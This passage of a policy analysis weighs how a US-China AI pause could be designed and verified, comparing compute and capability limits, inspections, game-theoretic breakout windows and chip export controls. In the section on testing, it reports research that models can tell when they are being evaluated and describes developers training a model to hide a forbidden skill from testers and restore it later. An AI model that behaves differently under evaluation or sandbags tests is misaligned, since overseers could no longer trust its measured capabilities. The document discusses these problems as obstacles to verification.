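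Destroying chips would hurt the United States more than China, because on present numbers China's economy depends less on AI chips. In the discussion under the critical essay, its author suggests that the less dependent country might gain by setting off the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI. The provision would remove America's head start if AI development resumed, and would also give Beijing a threat that Washington could not fully match.

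### Can a treaty define a level of ability?

Capability would be the natural thing to limit, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts by banning superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

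Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute instead of capability because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. This difficulty is a bigger problem for a common ceiling than for a freeze in place. Chinese companies could legally train stronger models up to the ceiling, but none could be sure before a run whether its model would stay below it or far exceed it. Under a freeze in place, nobody would have a legitimate reason to start a run meant to produce a stronger model, so inspectors could treat any very large run as suspicious.

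Measuring a finished model is difficult too. METR, a research organization in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post, METR reported time horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautioned that these values were not robust.

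The highest of these values is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, a factor of 24 would be about a year and a half of progress, more than twice the average Chinese lag. A treaty with a 100-hour limit would permit GPT-5.6 Sol under two of the three values and forbid it under the third.

A second case shows how much the software around a model matters. ARC Prize tests AI systems on interactive puzzles that people can solve, and on September 3, 2026 it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models, which is sensible for a ranking. The higher score is more relevant to a limit on dangerous capabilities,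 because it is closer to what the model can do when OpenAI runs it.

The parties would have to settle such choices in advance, and each would know which choice suited its own models. It is easier to agree on a comparison between two models than on an absolute level, because errors in a test affect both models if inspectors run them under identical conditions. This helps a freeze in place, where inspectors need to know only whether a country's new model is better than its old ones. For a common ceiling, inspectors could compare models with the best American one, but American companies would then have to let Chinese inspectors test it at full strength.

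A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, and its score is then weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people.

Developers would have an incentive to exploit this, because under a ceiling they would want scores just below the limit instead of the high scores they want on public tests. A company could train a model to fail at a forbidden skill while leaving most of the skill intact, then restore it later with a little more training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies with money at stake to treat the conditions for relaxing an agreement similarly, working to satisfy the wording of a condition whatever its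 purpose. He also notes that the measures that best capture the danger are usually the hardest to verify.

Unreleased models are a problem mainly for a freeze in place. The parties would have to record each country's level of model capability on the first day, but a finished model can exist for months before outsiders can test it freely, as OpenAI's o3 did. If only released models counted, a company could keep using a stronger one internally. If unreleased models counted too, each government would have to reveal its companies' best models to its rival, and some companies might hide a model.

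### Inspectors in the laboratories

Checking for unreleased models would require inspections inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's leading laboratories. They would have broad access to the buildings and could read, but not alter, the code, staff messages, work logs and records of chip use. The proposal requires no new technology, since the companies already run most of the monitoring systems the inspectors would use.

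Inspectors with that much access could probably tell whether a known laboratory was building a stronger model, but they could not find an undeclared laboratory. For that, governments would still need to count chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that efforts at restraint get much of their leverage from AI's reliance on large amounts of compute from a narrow supply chain. A limit on capability that ignored chips would give up that leverage.

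These inspections, like those under a compute cap, would spread American methods. AI Frontiers argues that the leak might not be much worse than what happens already, which is possible given how closely Chinese companies follow American ones. Under a common ceiling, the leak would do limited harm because China would be catching up anyway. Under a freeze in place, Chinese companies could not use what they learned until the freeze ended. They would then restart with American methods as well as their own, so the inspections that made the freeze credible would also reduce the American lead it was meant to preserve.

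Someone must also decide what the evidence means. Plan A imagines a dispute in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds signs of a way for models to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. The critical essay objects that this is not a procedure. Countries usually sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by strength, and its author thinks both would hesitate to join one that left so much undecided.

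Kokotajlo answered that openness about research would still be a large improvement on the present, and that he would welcome a better procedure. That is a fair comparison with having no deal, but a moving ceiling would still be difficult because both countries must agree each time it rises. If either country can block a rise, the one that expects to gain less from the next level can hold the other back. A freeze in place needs fewer decisions because the level never changes, so the countries have the hard argument only once, at signing.

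### What tests are good for

Despite these problems, a limit on capability has the advantage of targeting what makes a model dangerous, however little compute its training used. A self-driving car or a medical system may take a great deal of compute to train without posing the kind of threat a halt is meant to prevent. Such systems need exemptions under a FLOP limit, and Scher and colleagues' draft lets its technical body grant them. They would not need exemptions under a capability limit.

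Companies already use capability tests to decide when to add safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which sets capability levels at which the company must tighten its security and release controls. Regulators have relied on training compute instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company policies show that developers can act on test results, but they only set out what a company must do as capability rises. Each company also runs its own tests, whereas a treaty would need results that a rival believed.

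The main weakness of acting on a test is still that the model already exists by then, and Barnett expects disagreement about how risky it would be to use. Testing at intervals during training would help, since inspectors could stop a run as it neared the line. An agreement could also set the line well below the level that worries people. The margin needed depends on how wrong the tests can be, and METR's three values suggest it would have to be very large.

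Tests work better as a warning within a compute limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors demand copies of a medium-sized model both during training and once it is finished. Testing these copies would show whether training methods had improved despite the research ban, so that the technical body could lower the FLOP limit. A misleading test would do less damage under this arrangement, because the compute limit would still hold. Finke suggests that signatories can put accuracy ahead of easy checking when the leader's advantage is larger, presumably because a leader with more time can tolerate more doubt. By that reasoning, a lead of about seven months is an argument for keeping the compute limit.

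### Red lines for particular abilities

Several recent proposals avoid measuring general ability by prohibiting particular abilities or uses, usually called red lines. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. With weeks left before that deadline, the closest the United States and China have come is promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and involved in military decisions. Both promises restrict how militaries use AI without limiting what a model may be able to do.

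A red line on AI that builds better AI would matter most to the two countries' relative positions. According to a Fudan University commentary on Anthropic's call for a global pause, the company sees this as the critical point because once AI systems can develop their own successors, humans would play a smaller part in training and progress could outpace governments' ability to respond. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

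A ban on automated AI research would favor China, because the United States could widen its lead most by using its chips to run research agents. Washington might still agree to one, since American companies are likely to reach a dangerous level of capability first and would be the first to face an accident.

Such a ban would be hard to define by ability, because the skills of a good AI researcher overlap heavily with those of a good programmer, and companies sell programming models to many customers. Plan A proposes only that publicly released models be bad at AI research, which would leave the strongest models inside the laboratories. A ban on using agents for AI research would do less harm to ordinary products. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors in the laboratories could enforce it, along with limits on further training of finished models. Outside the laboratories, a research agent would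 be very hard to spot among millions of programming agents.

Red lines against helping people make biological weapons would barely change either gap, since neither country's position depends on selling that ability. They also fit CCTV's distinction between security threats and technological competition. Friedman, who rejects Plan A, thinks common tests for specific catastrophic abilities would be worthwhile. Such a line is easier to agree on than a halt because it restricts much less, and both countries could respect it while racing ahead in everything else.

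### The two freezes compared

The table compares a compute-threshold freeze with the two versions of a capability-based freeze. Neither government has endorsed any of these designs, so the last two rows are inferences from what each country would gain or lose.

| | Compute-threshold freeze | Common ceiling on ability | Freeze in place on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | Shrinks as better methods let newly trained models match the old ones | Ends when China reaches the ceiling, after about a year on Gan's assumptions | Stays as wide as on the day of signing |
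| American compute lead in training | Worth almost nothing at 10^24 FLOP, and more at 10^27 | Speeds the climb to a high ceiling, then has little use | Has little use, since neither side may build a stronger model |
| American compute lead in deployment | Remains and probably grows | Remains, unless tests allow for long reasoning and many attempts | Remains, and works with better models |
| Capacity to restart | America has more chips; old models matter less each year | America has more chips but equal models | America has more chips and better models |
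| Ease of checking | Easiest: inspectors count chips and running time, but may miss small hidden clusters | Hardest: China trains legally up to a line that tests locate poorly | In between: inspectors compare new models with old ones, but must know of unreleased models |
| Washington's likely preference | Dislikes a low limit; a high one also lets China catch up | Likes it least, unless it values chips far above models | Likes it best of the three |
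| Beijing's likely preference | Acceptable if the limit is low and people still do most of the research | Likes it best, if it can accept the inspections | Likes it least, unless it also gains access to chips |

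## Which gap decides how long a pause can be kept?

The comparison of the three freezes assumes that both countries obey. A government considering signing would also ask what happens after a breakout, when the other side secretly resumes development. The response window is the time a government has to answer a breakout before it loses its position. Slow and imperfect inspections may be good enough if the window is long, but if it is short, even good inspectors could find the cheating too late.

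Gan's preprint, the source of the catch-up equation above, calculates this window from both gaps. In Gan's model, a lead in model quality gives the leader time to respond, the follower's compute determines how much time, and growth in compute gradually eliminates that time.

### Why a six-month lead lasts twelve months

In Gan's catch-up equation, the follower's monthly progress is a + δG, where G is the gap in ability, a is what the follower's own research adds each month, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the time the follower needs to catch up is

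T* = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

The fraction δG/a compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research on the day the leader stops.

If the starting gap is 1, a follower that has stayed steadily six months behind was covering a sixth of it, or 0.167, each month. In this constant-speed version, diffusion initially supplies about 0.133 of that and the follower's own research about 0.034. At its original speed, the follower would catch up in six months. But diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so after six months 31% of the gap remains and the follower is moving at less than half its original speed. It covers the last part almost entirely through its own research and catches up after 12 months.

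The more a follower depends on diffusion, the longer a halted leader stays ahead. For the follower to take 12 months to catch up, diffusion would have to supply 94% of its progress if it starts four months behind, 80% if it starts six months behind and 58% if it starts eight months behind. The full model, in which research also speeds up as compute grows and models improve, gives the 81% mentioned earlier.

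### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan then includes the window in a game-theoretic model. Two governments decide whether to sign an agreement and pay for monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances. If monitors discover a breakout in time, the other government can restart its own program.

As in the invented example earlier, survival is worth 1 and full control over the future another 4. A race would split control equally. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

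| What the two countries do | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| One breaks out and the other never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 for the one that breaks out |
| One keeps waiting while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 for the one that waits |

A government tempted to cheat could gain 0.7 by succeeding (3.2 instead of 2.5) and lose 1.5 if monitors caught it (1.0 instead of 2.5). If monitoring produces m findings a month on average against a cheat, the chance of catching one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

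m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter cheating. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and the chance of catching a cheat in time is only 32%. A 32% chance is sufficient because a cheat has about twice as much to lose as to gain.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and no country would accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. So m can be at most 0.0556 findings a month, and the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

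Making cheating a bad bet is a weak standard of safety, because at the minimum level of monitoring a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that would tolerate only a 10% chance of a successful breakout would need about 0.19 findings a month, three and a half times the most that either side would accept. Real governments would probably want a stricter standard, so 6.89 months is best read as a minimum.

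### A window that closes while the models stand still

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Research has diminishing returns to compute, so four times the compute only doubles its speed. The speed of research with a given model therefore doubles every 12 months. Neither country's public models change during the pause, so a secret program that starts in month 18 faces the same model-quality gap as one that starts on the first day. But it can do research 2.8 times as fast, so it catches up sooner.

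| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The pause is supportable while monitoring can deter both countries at a price both will pay. The last date on which this holds is month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The pause in Plan A would last five years.

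The date is sensitive to the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would be supportable until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the pause would not be supportable even on the first day. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's program shortens the supportable period to 10.9 months. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research can lengthen it, because pausing becomes safer, so each government has more to lose by breaking out and will pay more for monitoring. In the example, this requirement moves the date to month 25.5.

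### Equal compute against equal models

Gan changes the gaps one at a time to see what each contributes. In the upper rows of the table, the follower stays six months behind but has more compute, which is represented as faster research of its own. Gan reduces diffusion to match, so the follower's starting speed stays the same. In the lower rows, the countries have equal models and compute. A country that breaks out is then ahead immediately, so the window becomes the time a secret program needs to build a decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress.

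| Situation | Window at the start (months) | Window after 24 months | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, own research at 13% of the leader's speed (main case) | 12.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, own research at 27% | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, own research at 42% | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, own research at 71%, no diffusion | 6.0 | 1.7 | never |
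| Six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | 1.2 | never |
| Equal models and compute, 6-month lead decisive | 6.0 | 1.7 | never |
| Equal models and compute, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Equal models and compute, 18-month lead decisive | 18.0 | 6.5 | 22.8 |

With equal compute, a six-month lead in models gives the leader only 4.4 months to respond, which is too short to support a pause at the baseline cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would reduce the required window to 3.45 months, so a pause could at least begin.

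That row both equalizes compute and removes diffusion. Restoring the original diffusion in the same equations cuts the catch-up time further, from 4.4 months to about 3.7. So the extra compute accounts for the whole fall from 12 months, and removing diffusion slightly offsets it.

The main case probably overstates how long a pause between the United States and China could last. Its follower does research at 13% of the leader's speed, which implies 1.7% of the leader's compute, because research speed grows with the square root of compute. China has about a seventh of America's compute. If Chinese companies used it as efficiently as American ones, their research would run at about 38% of the American speed. That lies between the table's second and third rows, so the pause could be kept for about four months instead of 19.

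A separate estimate supports the same conclusion. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow closely. In Gan's model, a follower that stays 13.5 months behind without any diffusion must do research at about 46% of the leader's speed, which would end support within about two months. Both calculations apply today's figures to a model of a later stage of AI, so they are a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size. They suggest that the compute gap does much to keep Washington's window open.

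In the main case, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months, because the follower advances mostly by copying. If China depended more on its own research, chip controls would matter more and secrecy less. Every chip China gains would leave the United States less time to respond to a breakout.

China also needs time to respond if the United States breaks the agreement, and the compute gap shortens that time. Gan sets it at 12 months in the main case, without deriving it from the leader's compute. Suppose that both countries have equal models, as at the end of a common ceiling, that a 12-month lead is decisive, and that China has a seventh of the United States' compute. By the equation for equal rivals, adjusted for China's smaller stock of chips, a secret Chinese program would need about 22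 months to build a lead that an American program could build in 12. Even with equal models, Beijing would therefore have less warning than Washington and would need stricter inspections.

### If compute stopped growing

Gan's equation for equal rivals shows what happens without growth in compute. After d months of pause, the window is

(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, and Δ is the number of months of full-speed progress that makes a lead decisive. If research capacity doubles every year, γ is 0.058. If Δ is 12 months, e^(γΔ) is 2 and the window is initially 12 months long. After 24 months (d = 24), e^(−γd) has fallen to a quarter, and the window is ln(1.25) / 0.058, or about 3.9 months.

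When γ is close to zero, e^(γΔ) − 1 is almost exactly γΔ and e^(−γd) is almost exactly 1, so the expression is approximately (1/γ) × ln(1 + γΔ). The logarithm of 1 plus a very small number is almost the number itself, so as γ shrinks toward zero the expression approaches (1/γ) × γΔ = Δ, which doesn't depend on the date d. Without growth in compute, the window would still be 12 months after ten years.

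If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, equal rivals with a decisive lead of 12 months could also support a longer pause, until about month 22 instead of month 12.4. American compute will slightly more than double in 2026, so the model's faster rate may be too pessimistic for the near future.

A freeze that limits only what models can do has a serious weakness. Both countries could comply fully while new data centers made it possible for each to break out of the agreement faster every month. Tests of the models would not detect this change. Such an agreement would need inspections that become stricter each year, an early date for restarting, or a limit on new chips.

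A limit on chips would not be enough if training methods kept improving. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year and were counted as extra compute, support between equal rivals would end around month 15 even if nobody added chips. That is only a few months later than if compute grew at Gan's rate and methods did not improve. The agreement would therefore need the ban on training research that Scher and colleagues propose, or something close to it.

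In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the economist Barry Eichengreen and his colleagues Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday propose ending production of chips that can train models and making chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would phase out the old chips as companies installed the new ones. This would allow new data centers without shortening the window so much. The three think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. In Gan's terms, the compute available to a secret program would fall while services to customers kept growing.

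Both countries would have to give up training chips, and China has far fewer to begin with. Simply stopping new chips would hold China at a seventh of American compute, which is what Beijing fears most from a halt. Beijing therefore has good reason to refuse the limit that would allow the longest pause.

### Who expects to win the race

A pause also can't be kept as long if the leader expects to do better in a race. In Gan's main case, each country would win half the control, and the last supportable date is month 18.9. That date falls to month 10.8 if the leader's share is 55% and to month 2.9 if it is 60%, but moves out to month 25.7 if it is 45%. A larger share for the leader lowers the follower's payoff from pausing, because the model assumes that a pause leaves each country with the share it would have won in a race. The follower's payoff from a successful breakout stays the same, so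 the follower has more to gain by cheating and less reason to pay for inspectors.

In the earlier invented example, the United States expected 70% of the influence from a race. With that share, the same formulas require a window of about 16 months. Only 12 months are available at the start, so no pause would be supportable.

But the shares under a halt can differ from those a race would produce. Suppose the United States would get 70% by racing and 55% under the halt. China then gains more by pausing, and the required window falls to nine months. The main case provides a window that long until about month 11. Terms that favor the weaker side can therefore make a pause last longer, as long as the stronger side signs. With these numbers the United States would sign because racing carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but at a lower risk it might not.

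### Weak points in the model

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values that governments place on survival and control, and nobody has measured the cost of monitoring in these units. The model also assumes a single path for the follower, and its inputs from the AI Futures Project are forecasts by a small group of people. One of these inputs, the time AI takes to get from the bottom to the top of Gan's scale of ability, has little effect on the date. Doubling it from 18 months to 36 moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

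The definition of losing one's position matters much more. The main case counts a breakout as decisive if the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. But if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited out the whole 36-month pause, the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. If only reaching the top first mattered, such a breakout would not be decisive in the main case. For it to be decisive, the follower's temporary lead would have to be useful in itself, for example in war or cyberattacks.

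How long a pause can be kept also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The game assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but the simulated race in the same paper carries an 80% risk. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring cannot deter cheating. Safety research during the pause lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible after 6.1 months, so the pause is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the simulated risk is much lower, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that support ends almost at once. The model therefore favors agreement most at intermediate levels of risk, where a race is worth avoiding but the leader would still resume it if the follower cheated.

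The preprint dates from November 2026 and seems to have no peer-reviewed version or published reply. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output. A reader can check the 6.89 months, the 4.4 months with equal compute and month 12.4 with a calculator, since they follow from the stated equations. The 18.9 months also depends on a simulation.

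### What inspections reveal

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat those costs as negligible beside the costs of arming and conflict. They argue that the real obstacle is what inspectors learn by accident. Inspections must show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side can use the information against it. If no inspection can do both, the states cannot make a deal.

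In their model, if inspections gave away nothing useful, some agreement would always be possible, no matter how tempting cheating was or how slow the response. Inspectors could have full access and would detect cheating at once, leaving the victim no worse off than without a deal. Gan's time limit similarly disappears if monitoring costs nothing, because the parties can always do more of it. The two accounts differ on what makes monitoring burdensome.

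Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had suspended its programs by 1996. It believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which they could count by spying, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most arms agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

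The warship case supports limiting compute rather than ability. Satellites can find a very large data center without anyone's permission, but inspectors would have to enter a laboratory to learn what its models can do. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be a bigger problem at sites that hold other secrets, and AI laboratories hold many. Their argument also makes the shrinking window a bigger problem than Gan's resource costs imply, because inspectors need to look more closely as the window closes, and closer inspection reveals more secrets.

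### Does a close race make agreement easier?

Gan treats the risk of catastrophe in a race as the same whether the rivals are close or far apart. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager take a different view in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023; published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024). In their model, two states divide their effort between performance and safety, and the winner may cause a disaster when it uses the new technology.

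Their capability measure reflects resources such as national income or military spending, so it is closer to the compute gap than to the gap between models. When each state knows the other's capability and even a tiny lead wins the race for certain, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is

gap in capability / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state loses when its rival wins. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.5, the leader can be somewhat cautious and has a 56% chance of avoiding a disaster. If the gap is only 0.1, the chance falls to 11% because the leader cuts back on safety to stay ahead. The effect is weaker when luck plays a larger part in who wins. The model doesn't include calendar time, growth in compute or a pause, so it can't be used to estimate how long an agreement would last.

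If they are right, a smaller compute gap would make a race more dangerous and an agreement more valuable, but in Gan's model it would also leave less time to catch cheating. Gan's formulas allow a rough test of which effect is stronger. With the follower six months behind and compute equal, raising the risk of catastrophe in a race from 40% to 50% shortens the required window from 6.89 months to 4.9, which is still more than the 4.4 months available. Raising the risk above about 53% does not help either, because restarting would then be too dangerous for the threat to restart to be believable. On these numbers, extra danger makes both governments want a pause more but does not make it supportable.

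The inspection system affects how much a country can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement by how much the first state to abandon it improves its chance of winning the race. By that test, the paper favors agreements that rely on verification because they make it harder for a defector to build a large lead, even though they may make sudden defection easier. Gan's window measures the same danger in months. A pause that left both countries with large, growing stocks of unrestricted chips would do badly on both measures.

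## Could chips or unequal limits be traded for an agreement?

Each form of halt leaves one government with less than it wants, but that government might still sign if it got something else in return. Chips are the obvious thing to offer China, since Washington controls the supply of the best ones and China is short of them. Negotiators could also adjust the number of chips in small steps to reach a bargain.

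In the invented example, when a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, Washington refuses a halt that freezes only models, because it would leave the United States with a 0.55 share of influence. Beijing refuses a halt that also freezes chip stocks, because it would leave China with a 0.2 share. Both would accept an American share between 0.65 and 0.73, and a halt that let China's chip stock grow by an agreed amount could produce a share in that range.

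### Do export controls help or hinder a deal?

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, argues for more pressure on China in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks Beijing will refuse any real limit as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He would close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips, which he estimates could stretch the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He prefers this to loosening export controls and hoping that China behaves well once it has caught up, or waiting for an AI disaster to frighten both governments, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened Washington and Moscow in 1962.

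McGuire argues that if Beijing saw a wide and growing gap, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply, because better American models would make cheating easier to detect and punish. He wants export controls kept out of the talks, so he does not offer to relax them in exchange for an agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closer to such a trade, because it would let members buy chips from one another by default.

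In the invented example, pressure helps if Beijing is too optimistic about a race and the pressure corrects that. Suppose Washington expects 0.7 of the influence from a race, while Beijing expects to catch up and get 0.5. At 15% risk, Washington demands at least 0.65 and Beijing at least 0.46, which add up to more than 1, so they cannot agree. If tighter controls convinced Beijing that it would get only 0.3, it would settle for 0.27 and a deal would be possible. Once the two governments expect the same result, more pressure worsens China's terms without widening the bargaining range, which depends on how dangerous the race is. Washington might also see less reason to stop if it had a two-year lead.

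The opposing argument is that Washington should ease its chip controls before seeking a halt. The Communist Party teaches that foreign powers humiliated China for a century because it was technologically backward, and it has made catching up a central part of its program. Beijing is therefore unlikely to sign away its chance to draw level, and the only realistic halt may be one with the same ceiling for both countries. If so, successful controls make that agreement harder for Washington to accept, because they widen the lead it would have to give up.

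Arms control history gives this some support. McGuire himself credits the hotline and the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 to the fright of the Cuban missile crisis nine months earlier. A widening American lead did not cause that fright. Washington and Moscow did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in launchers.

Controls may also make China distrust any American proposal. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks believe that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins, and so treat the competition as zero-sum. Beijing has accused Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Chinese officials who believe that would suspect a halt of having the same purpose.

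### What the record shows

The only official AI talks held under Biden took place in Geneva in 2024. By McGuire's account, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Each side of the dispute can cite this account. China cared enough about chips for relief from the controls to have value in a negotiation, but its complaints also crowded out the discussion of safety.

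Washington has since eased some export controls in exchange for money. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, calls the December 2025 decision on the H200 a "pay-to-play scheme" in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), because the government took a quarter of the revenue. The announced terms included no Chinese promise on AI. Days earlier, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said he was unsure whether China would accept the H200, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). FDD noted reports that Beijing would limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programs, and Beijing did limit purchases through most of 2026.

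By September 2026, chip controls had almost disappeared from the two governments' public agenda. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said Washington had taken all national security controls "off the table", and China's list of eight results from the Xi-Trump summit did not mention chip controls. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who found their absence strange because Xi had raised the subject regularly with Biden. He attributed it to China's growing confidence in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market this year, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%.

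Those market shares exaggerate China's strength, since a company can dominate a market where supply falls far short of demand. Huawei will still produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But if Beijing feels able to wait for Chinese chips, it will give up less for American ones.

The November rule on remote access tested that calm. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and promised any countermeasures it thought necessary. Trump and Xi still met within days and agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The two countries reached this small agreement despite tighter controls, and had come no closer to a large one when controls were looser the year before. This is thin evidence, because neither government has ever offered to trade chips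 for limits on AI development.

Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s also suggests that finished chips may be the wrong thing to offer. Memory and chipmaking machines would do more for China, because they would let it expand its own production. Washington has good reason to prefer selling chips, since it could stop deliveries if China cheated, whereas chipmaking machines would keep producing for years. Beijing would see Washington's control over deliveries as a weakness of the offer, because it does not want to depend on a supply that a rival can cut off.

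Timing raises a similar problem. If China received chips before signing, it could keep them and refuse to sign, and they would improve its prospects in a race. Promises of chips after signing are only as reliable as American policy, which banned the H20 in 2025 and allowed it again three months later. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Bessent challenged Lutnick in the Situation Room this month amid a dispute within the administration over chip sales. Easing chip restrictions in installments under a treaty would protect both sides better than easing them beforehand.

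### A fixed ratio, for warships and for chips

Unequal limits have been part of successful treaties before. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Britain then had the largest fleet, and the United States had the largest building program and the industry to complete it. Japan was a clear third and was spending nearly a third of its government's budget on its navy.

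Japan's delegates had asked for 70% of the American figure. American codebreakers were reading their cables, so Washington knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%. Japan also got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. A smaller Japanese fleet would therefore face an American one operating far from a well-equipped port.

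The battleship limits held for nearly 15 years. Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not their number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan close to 70% in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Many naval officers considered this an insult, and an ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. Officers who opposed the ratios gained control of the navy. Japan then demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it left the treaty system.

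A chip treaty could set a ratio between the two countries' chip stocks, measured in H100-equivalents. The table starts from the stocks at the end of 2025, roughly 14.4 million in the United States and 2 million in China.

| Ratio, US to China | China's limit if the US keeps 14.4 million | Change for China | US limit if China keeps 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1.4 million | −0.6 million | 20 million |
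| 7.2 to 1 (present) | 2.0 million | none | 14.4 million |
| 3 to 1 | 4.8 million | +2.8 million | 6.0 million |
| 5 to 3 (as in 1922) | 8.6 million | +6.6 million | 3.3 million |
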